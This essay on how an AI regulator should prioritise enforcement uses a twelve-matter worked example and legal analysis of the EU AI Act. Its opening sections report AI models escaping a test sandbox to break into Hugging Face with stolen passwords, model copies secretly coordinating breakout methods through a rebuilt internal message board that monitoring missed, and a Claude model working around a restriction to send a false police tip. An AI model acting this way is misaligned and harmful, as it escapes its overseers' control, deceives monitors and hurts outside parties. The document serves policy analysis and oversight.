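If all three had arrived on the same morning, an AI authority should have made its first phone call about Grok, because there were new victims every hour, and assigned its largest team to the break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

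OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment. According to Faegre Drinker, they used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to a security test.

The break-in was over, but OpenAI's first repair of an earlier problem had already failed. According to a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, summarised in Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, copies of a model had used an internal software tool as a message board to exchange ways of breaking out. OpenAI shut the board down and closed the gaps that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The system meant to detect such behaviour missed it, and staff found the problem about two months later because of an unrelated outage.

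A statement that OpenAI had fixed the flaw would therefore not have justified lowering the priority. The cause could also recur elsewhere, since an Anthropic model had entered three outside organisations. The AI Office later sent formal requests to both companies. Its most urgent task was to make sure OpenAI kept the logs and the exact versions of both models.

Hugging Face could report the attack regardless of what the AI Act requires of OpenAI. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the victim of a breach has the same duties to notify authorities when the attacker is an AI agent as when it is not. If the breach affects personal data, EU law normally gives the victim 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority, which could pass on the warning.

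### Does the research exemption cover models under test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they escaped.

On the narrow reading, the Act therefore doesn't apply. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Küsters also thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 55 applies to models on the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that even the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release.

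On the wider reading, the exemption ends when the model leaves the test. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Recital 115 supports the wider reading, because it calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

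The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Although the accident involved Hugging Face's real servers, it hardly counts as such testing, which the Act defines as a way to gather data on a system used for its intended purpose. The recital is not conclusive either, since recitals help to interpret EU law but can't create duties that its articles leave out.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the exemption covers only work done before a model is deployed, and that use inside the developer's own company counts as deployment. On this reading, the Act would generally apply once staff in the EU use a model for ordinary work, with a narrow exception for models made only for scientific research. This could settle some cases, so the Office should ask whether OpenAI staff in the EU were already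 using the unreleased model for ordinary work.

The Act may be easier to apply to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Küsters describes one unreleased model, but Faegre Drinker names Sol and "a more powerful unreleased model", which implies that Sol was already available. If so, the exemption for testing before release wouldn't cover Sol's part in the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act would be much harder to apply to an attack by unreleased models alone.

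The narrow reading fits the wording better for a model that nobody has released or used outside tests. But it excludes the stage when developers first discover dangerous abilities. Küsters suggests that the Commission use the code of practice or new guidance to clarify how to report such incidents, and notes that aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights too. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts were also concerned that many incidents may go unreported. Until a court or the legislators settle the question, the Office should accept these reports without asking companies to concede that they had to file them.

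### Sexualised images made with Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The Grok case was clearly urgent without further analysis. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Securing the documents first was sensible, because X could otherwise have deleted them while officials were preparing the investigation.

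Other authorities opened inquiries under their own laws:

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Illegal content on X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Sexualised images made without consent |
| 3 February | Britain's ICO | Use of personal data |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Use of personal data |

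Several inquiries can be justified, because removing images, protecting personal data and prosecuting users require different powers. But victims first needed someone to stop the tool. X announced restrictions in mid-January, before three of these five inquiries had begun, but Reuters reporters could still obtain such images in later tests. One authority should have taken the lead in checking whether the restrictions worked, while the others preserved evidence and postponed questions that would take longer to answer.

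The AI Act's ban on such tools did not exist in January. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban, which began in December, covers tools designed to make these images and tools that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms such as X, so a similar complaint today would fall to both the Office and the Commission's platform team.

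### The false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions that Claude models took on real websites. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

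On its own, the tip deserves little of an AI authority's time, because it hurt nobody and the police could discard it. It is probably not a serious incident under the AI Act or a critical safety incident under SB 53. The research exemption is a weaker objection here than in the Hugging Face case because Haiku 4.5 was already on the market.

But it was also a near miss. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and Anthropic's monitoring didn't stop this one. Anthropic reported that in most of the cases it found, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That resembles the behaviour in the break-ins closely enough to treat the tip as evidence in the same investigation.

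The AI Office could do this by asking Anthropic, in their existing correspondence, how many similar actions the company's logs contain and why it took two months to find this one.

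## Which AI risks each selection rule leaves unchecked

An authority can handle every urgent report well and still neglect some kinds of risk for years because they never reach the top of its list. Its selection rule largely determines which kinds it neglects. The invented example below ranks the same twelve matters in six ways.

### Twelve matters and four places

Suppose a single authority enforces the whole AI Act and all the Act's duties already apply. It has four investigators, who provide 48 staff-months this year, and each can take one matter in that time. The authority has heard of twelve matters, eight through complaints and four from researchers, employees and its own analysts.

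| Matter | Harm (€m) | Probability | Chance of success | Staff-months | Expected harm prevented (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that promises refunds the seller won't pay | 5 | 100% | 80% | 2 | 4 |
| App that undresses people in photos | 40 | 100% | 70% | 10 | 28 |
| Missing summary of training data | 5 | 50% | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| Unlabelled deepfakes of politicians | 10 | 100% | 60% | 4 | 6 |
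| Medical chatbot that gives wrong doses | 25 | 80% | 60% | 6 | 12 |
| AI agent that broke into another company | 50 | 60% | 50% | 12 | 15 |
| Biased hiring software | 50 | 80% | 60% | 10 | 24 |
| Credit scoring that penalises some postcodes | 20 | 70% | 50% | 7 | 7 |
| Slow emotional dependence on a companion chatbot | 80 | 50% | 50% | 12 | 20 |
| Small developer's open model that helps hackers | 100 | 20% | 40% | 8 | 8 |
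| Frontier model used only inside its maker | 1,000 | 4% | 40% | 12 | 16 |
| Model that may help someone make a pathogen, no incident yet | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 12 | 30 |

The harm is what would follow if the authority did nothing and its suspicion were right. The probability is the chance that this harm occurs. The last column multiplies harm, probability and chance of success, assuming that a successful case prevents all the harm and a failed one prevents none.

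### What the authority chooses under each rule

Five of the rules use a single fact about each matter. The sixth is a mixed portfolio with four places. One is for a visible harm, one for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and one for a harm that victims rarely notice or report. For each of these three places, the authority picks the matter of that type where it expects to prevent the most harm. It fills the fourth by drawing lots among the remaining nine matters.

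The next table gives the facts behind each rule, with the authority's choices in bold.

| Matter | Order of first complaint | Provider's turnover (€bn) | Documented harm so far (€m) | Chance of success per staff-month | News articles | Mixed portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund chatbot | **1** | 10 | 3 | **40%** | 40 | 1 in 9 |
| Undressing app | 5 | 0.05 | **20** | 7% | **700** | **Chosen** |
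| Missing summary | 6 | **250** | 1 | **80%** | **300** | 1 in 9 |
| Political deepfakes | **2** | **150** | **5** | **15%** | **900** | 1 in 9 |
| Medical chatbot | **4** | 0.5 | **8** | **10%** | 120 | 1 in 9 |
| Agent break-in | 7 | **40** | **12** | 4% | **500** | 1 in 9 |
| Hiring software | 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 6% | 10 | **Chosen** |
| Credit scoring | **3** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7% | 0 | 1 in 9 |
| Emotional dependence | None | 1 | 2 | 4% | 80 | 1 in 9 |
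| Small open model | None | 0.01 | 0 | 5% | 5 | 1 in 9 |
| Internal frontier model | None | **30** | 0 | 3% | 20 | 1 in 9 |
| Pathogen risk | None | 20 | 0 | 3% | 60 | **Chosen** |

| Selection rule | Staff-months used | Expected harm prevented (€m) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of complaint | 19 | 29 |
| Largest provider | 29 | 39 |
| Worst harm already seen | 32 | 61 |
| Best chance of success per staff-month | 13 | 24 |
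| Public and political attention | 27 | 51 |
| Mixed portfolio | 39 on average | 92 on average |

Under all five simple rules, the authority investigates the political deepfakes, which rank tenth of the twelve by expected harm prevented. It does not investigate the hiring software, the emotional dependence, the small open model or the pathogen risk under any of these rules.

The comparison makes the portfolio look better than it is, because no other rule uses the estimates in the first table. An authority that trusted those estimates completely would take the four matters with the highest estimates and prevent €102 million of harm, so the lottery reduces the harm prevented by €10 million. The success rule looks worse than it is because it leaves 35 staff-months unused. If the authority used that time to continue down the ranking, it would finish eight matters worth €91 million, about as much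 as the portfolio. But it would still leave out the break-in, the emotional dependence, the internal model and the pathogen risk, the four matters that need the most staff time.

### Harms that victims don't connect with AI

The hiring software does far more harm than the refund chatbot, but the first complaint about it arrived eighth, because rejected applicants can rarely tell that a program was responsible.

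*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harm that would probably never reach a public incident database. A credit-scoring model in a country where people don't speak English penalises certain postcodes, no victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model. In the table, credit scoring reaches the top four only under order of complaint, because one applicant happened to write in early. The one advantage of taking complaints in order is that an obscure matter has the same chance as a famous one if somebody complains in time.

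Emotional dependence also develops gradually, which makes it hard to record as an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly seldom appear in them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children, reaches the same conclusion about dependence and subtle persuasion. Every report of those incidents came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, so none includes a child's own account.

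Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the gap for a related harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with Americans who sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
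| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Of the 12 entries for 2025, only six are about individual people, and the rest are safety tests and general reports. An authority that looked only at the entries would see a very small problem that had grown sixfold. According to the estimates, the problem was very large and had grown by about two thirds, while the share of bad responses had fallen from 60 percent to a third. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, but even if they are ten times too high, the database missed nearly all of the problem.

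An authority can therefore learn little about such harms by waiting for a terrible case. It would do better to survey users and demand data from the companies, as Mengesha and colleagues suggest for harms too private or diffuse for individual reports to capture.

### Dangers that have not hurt anyone

The pathogen risk has caused no documented harm, so a rule based on past harm would put it at the top of the list only after the first attack. It also has no victims to complain. Investigating it has the lowest chance of success per staff-month, because the work needs rare experts and may prove nothing.

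The internal frontier model has no customers either. Developers may use such models for months before outsiders see them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. In the example, the authority selects the internal model only under the largest-provider rule, and only because its developer has a high turnover. If a young company with little revenue had built the same model, the authority would miss it under all five simple rules.

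Legal uncertainty in the EU adds to this neglect. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but Pistillo says it is an open question whether the AI Act covers such use. The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. An official choosing between a clear case about a public chatbot and a legally doubtful one about an internal model will usually pick the first, even if the internal model is more dangerous.

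Enforcement tools can also leave risks unchecked. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin noted in the same article that a provider can respond to a restriction by shutting down one model and using another. A ban on sales would not affect a model that its maker never sold. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their code of practice commitments, which would be a more useful start for a case about internal use.

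### Small companies, easy cases and famous ones

The largest-provider rule misses the small open model because its developer is small, and that developer would be hard to spot in incident data too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. It also found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any of the listed companies it studied except Alphabet. The count isn't adjusted for how many people use each product, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's products are more dangerous than a small developer's.

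The undressing app also comes from a tiny company. Order of complaint excludes it because its first victim's complaint was the fifth to arrive, and the success rule excludes it because the case needs ten staff-months. The medical chatbot's maker is too small for the largest-provider rule, and wrong doses are too technical to attract many reporters. Order of complaint excludes the break-in because the victim company took weeks to investigate, and the success rule excludes it because the legal argument is difficult.

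The success rule puts the missing summary first, because an official can prove the breach by looking at the company's website. The AI Office began in August by asking companies about missing summaries, though it sent harder questions about security at the same time. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests "a necessary first step" but said they are not enough on their own to enforce the Act. Easy cases are worth doing when they take a day or two, as long as the authority doesn't judge itself by the number it closes.

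Attention is a better guide than turnover in the example, because reporters do notice some serious harms. But attention also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that individual incidents may get less coverage once AI becomes routine, so a harm could disappear from the news because it has become common. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single keen contributor to the AI Incident Database often submits many of the reports about one incident, so the number of reports can mislead too.

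### How unofficial safe harbours form

Applying the same selection rule every year is more dangerous than neglecting a matter for one year, since the authority can take up that matter the next year. The OECD warns that an authority which systematically gives low priority to one kind of case may create "de facto unofficial safe harbours" without deciding to. In its example, an authority always takes the largest cases, and companies may conclude that it will never prosecute cases below a certain size, even though the law sets no such threshold.

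Each of the five simple rules could create such a safe harbour for AI:

| Selection rule | What companies could learn to do |
|---|---|
| Order of complaint | Build systems whose victims can't tell that AI was involved |
| Largest provider | Release risky products through a small supplier |
| Worst harm already seen | Take large risks that have not yet gone wrong |
| Best chance of success per staff-month | Keep few records and contest every step |
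| Public and political attention | Avoid famous victims and settle quietly with those who might talk |

Few companies would plan this. More likely, careful companies would find that their safety work costs money and that their careless competitors never get into trouble.

Competition law provides good evidence of such a pattern. *Priority Setting as A Double-Edged Sword* (Brook, 2020) covers about 1,700 enforcement actions by the European Commission and five national authorities. After a 2004 reform gave the authorities more freedom to choose cases, they concentrated on clear-cut breaches and mostly ignored or settled cases about agreements with some public benefit, such as protecting jobs or the environment. Brook concludes that companies can reasonably assume the authorities will tolerate such agreements, even ones that don't qualify for a legal exception.

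Brook had to infer this tolerance from missing cases, since authorities rarely explain why they did nothing. Brook also tested other explanations, such as companies getting better at following the law, and found that they don't account for the pattern. Brook accepts that authorities can legitimately focus on the worst breaches. The harm comes from protecting a whole class of conduct without saying so. An AI authority could, in the same way, quietly tolerate biased systems that serve a popular purpose, such as detecting benefit fraud.

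Filling one place in the portfolio at random makes it harder to rely on a safe harbour. Each of the nine remaining matters has an 11 percent chance of selection in a year. If the list stayed the same for five years, each would have a 45 percent chance of being selected at least once (1 − (8/9)⁵). Under any of the five simple rules, a matter outside the top four would have no chance of selection while the ranking stayed the same.

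### Warning shots and everyday harms

In July, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Since then, AI agents from several companies have broken into outside organisations, and the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. No comparable event has drawn attention to biological weapons. If the Office now moves most of its safety staff to containing agents, it will have followed the rule of pursuing the worst harm already seen, and Touzet's warning will apply even more to biology.

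However, the argument for investigating a danger without an incident depends on a probability that nobody knows. In the example, the pathogen risk is among the four most valuable matters if its probability is above about 0.5 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would be worth only €3 million and rank eleventh. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. An authority can limit the resources it wastes if its estimate is too high by starting small. For example, it can have two specialists examine the developer's own biological tests for a month, and end the investigation if the tests are good.

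Digital-rights groups have the opposite concern: they fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from deployers, the companies and public bodies that use AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the standard example. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk when selecting claims for checks. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The parents could see the demand for repayment but not the risk score behind it, so for years nobody could complain about the algorithm.

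The current state of the AI Act supports the groups' concern. The AI Office can already enforce duties on providers of the most capable models, but the main rules on hiring and credit-scoring systems start only in December 2027. Mengesha and colleagues also note that the duty to report serious incidents with the most capable models covers providers but not deployers, so a company that uses such a model badly may know about the harm and have no duty under that rule to report it.

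Both concerns are justified, and they conflict less than they seem to because the work takes different expertise. The AI Office's biologists could do little about a biased hiring program in Portugal, and a Portuguese labour inspector could not test a frontier model. Everyday harms are neglected more because national authorities are slow than because the Office is interested in catastrophes. The two kinds of work still compete for budgets and ministers' attention, which is a good reason to give each a minimum share of staff that stays in place even after a month of dramatic news.

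### Political pressure on AI enforcement

The best-documented pressure on EU digital enforcement comes from the United States. In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal, Donald Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country that taxes the digital services of American technology companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest online platforms. According to Soares, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

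Trump then announced an investigation into EU trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes the promised tariffs as retaliation for the fine.

These disputes were about taxes and competition, not the AI Act, which the Commission kept enforcing. About a month after the tariff threat over Google, it sent its first requests for information, and it later sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission says publicly that the law is strong enough. A spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. In October, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the Commission said that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans.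 Another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, went too far when he said the Act was "fully enforced" (quoted by Cornelißen), because the main high-risk duties have not begun.

The pressure may still have had an effect. A request for information puts little burden on an American company, so it is a weak test of the Commission's independence. A large fine or a restriction on a leading American model would be a much better test. Outsiders also can't see the cases that officials considered and dropped, which is the same difficulty Brook faced with competition authorities.

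Tariff threats could distort an authority's choice of cases even if nobody orders it to drop one. If officials count a possible American tariff as part of the cost of a case, every case against an American company falls in the ranking, and cases against European and Chinese companies rise. Other governments would learn that threats work. The authority should leave retaliation out of its scoring. If political leaders want to stop a case for trade reasons, they should have to say so and take responsibility for the decision.

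Others are pushing the Commission to be tougher. Organisations including SaferAI argued in a July letter that the system's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Office to have the political backing, staff and expertise "to act immediately". An authority should be as careful with this pressure as with tariffs. A quick fine against a famous company would please its critics, but the quickest fine available would probably be for the missing summary.

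### Could a thinly spread authority deter anyone?

The OECD's note on prioritisation quotes a proverb that someone who chases two rabbits will catch neither. This is a serious objection to the mixed portfolio, because deterrence can require a minimum number of cases in one place, and an agency that spreads its cases across several may not reach that number in any of them.

Suppose four industries each have 100 companies that use AI. Breaking a rule saves a company €1 million, and the fine is €10 million, so a company that cares only about money will comply if its chance of a fine is above 10 percent. The authority can finish 12 cases a year.

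| How the authority uses its 12 cases | Chance of a fine for an offender | Companies deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Three in each industry | 3% | 0 |
| All 12 in one industry, announced in advance | 12% in that industry | 100 |
| All 12 in one industry, drawn in secret | 3% | 0 |

In this example, spreading cases evenly across industries deters nobody. Picking one industry by secret lottery doesn't deter anyone either, because each company faces only a one in four chance that its industry is chosen. To deter any companies, the authority has to concentrate its cases on one industry and announce which one.

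The objection is weaker for the most capable models, because few companies make them. If there are 12 such providers and the AI Office brings three cases a year, each provider has a 25 percent chance of facing one that year, and the maximum fine for the largest is far above €10 million. Touzet's advice to concentrate the Office's staff on these providers therefore fits a portfolio quite well, as long as the Office looks at several of their risks.

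The authority needs a different mix of cases for the many companies that deploy AI. Bringing one case each about hiring, credit and insurance would probably deter less than concentrating on one area at a time. The authority could announce a year-long campaign on hiring software, then move to credit scoring the next year. The drawback is that companies using AI in other areas would face little risk of enforcement in the meantime. A few random checks there would not deter many of them, but would help the authority choose its next campaign.

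A case can also be worth taking for reasons other than deterrence. Shutting down the undressing app protects its victims even if no other company notices. The OECD adds that a single case can remind other companies that conduct is illegal when nobody has challenged it recently. The reminder will mostly affect companies that had misunderstood the law, since calculating ones will still consider the size of the fine and their chance of getting caught.

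### The portfolio with half the staff

If the authority in the main example has only 24 staff-months, it can no longer fill four places properly. It has three main options.

| Option | Expected harm prevented (€m) |
|---|---|
| The two most valuable matters: the pathogen risk and the undressing app | 58 |
| The pathogen risk and one of the other eleven, drawn by lot | 43 on average |
| All four places, with half the staff on each | 46 at best |

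The last figure holds only if a case with half the staff has half the chance of success. If the chance is only a quarter as high, because a half-finished investigation rarely convinces a court, the four cases together prevent €23 million. The authority should therefore drop two of the places and staff the others fully. Expected harm prevented then falls by 37 percent, from €92 million to €58 million.

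With two places instead of four, filling one by lottery would also reduce the expected harm prevented by 26 percent, up from about 10 percent. But the two best matters need only 22 staff-months, which leaves two staff-months for short random checks, such as requests for documents from companies drawn by lot. These keep the chance of a check above zero without taking the place of a full investigation.

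The best option drops the hiring software, so an everyday harm by deployers goes unpursued when money is short, as rights groups fear. That outcome also depends on the guess that the pathogen's probability is 1 percent. If it is 0.7 percent, the pathogen case is worth €21 million, and the hiring software, worth €24 million, replaces it.

If the authority postpones the hiring case until next year, when it may have finished with the undressing app, something else will probably look more urgent by then. It should therefore set a date for opening the hiring case and require a written decision from its head to change that date.
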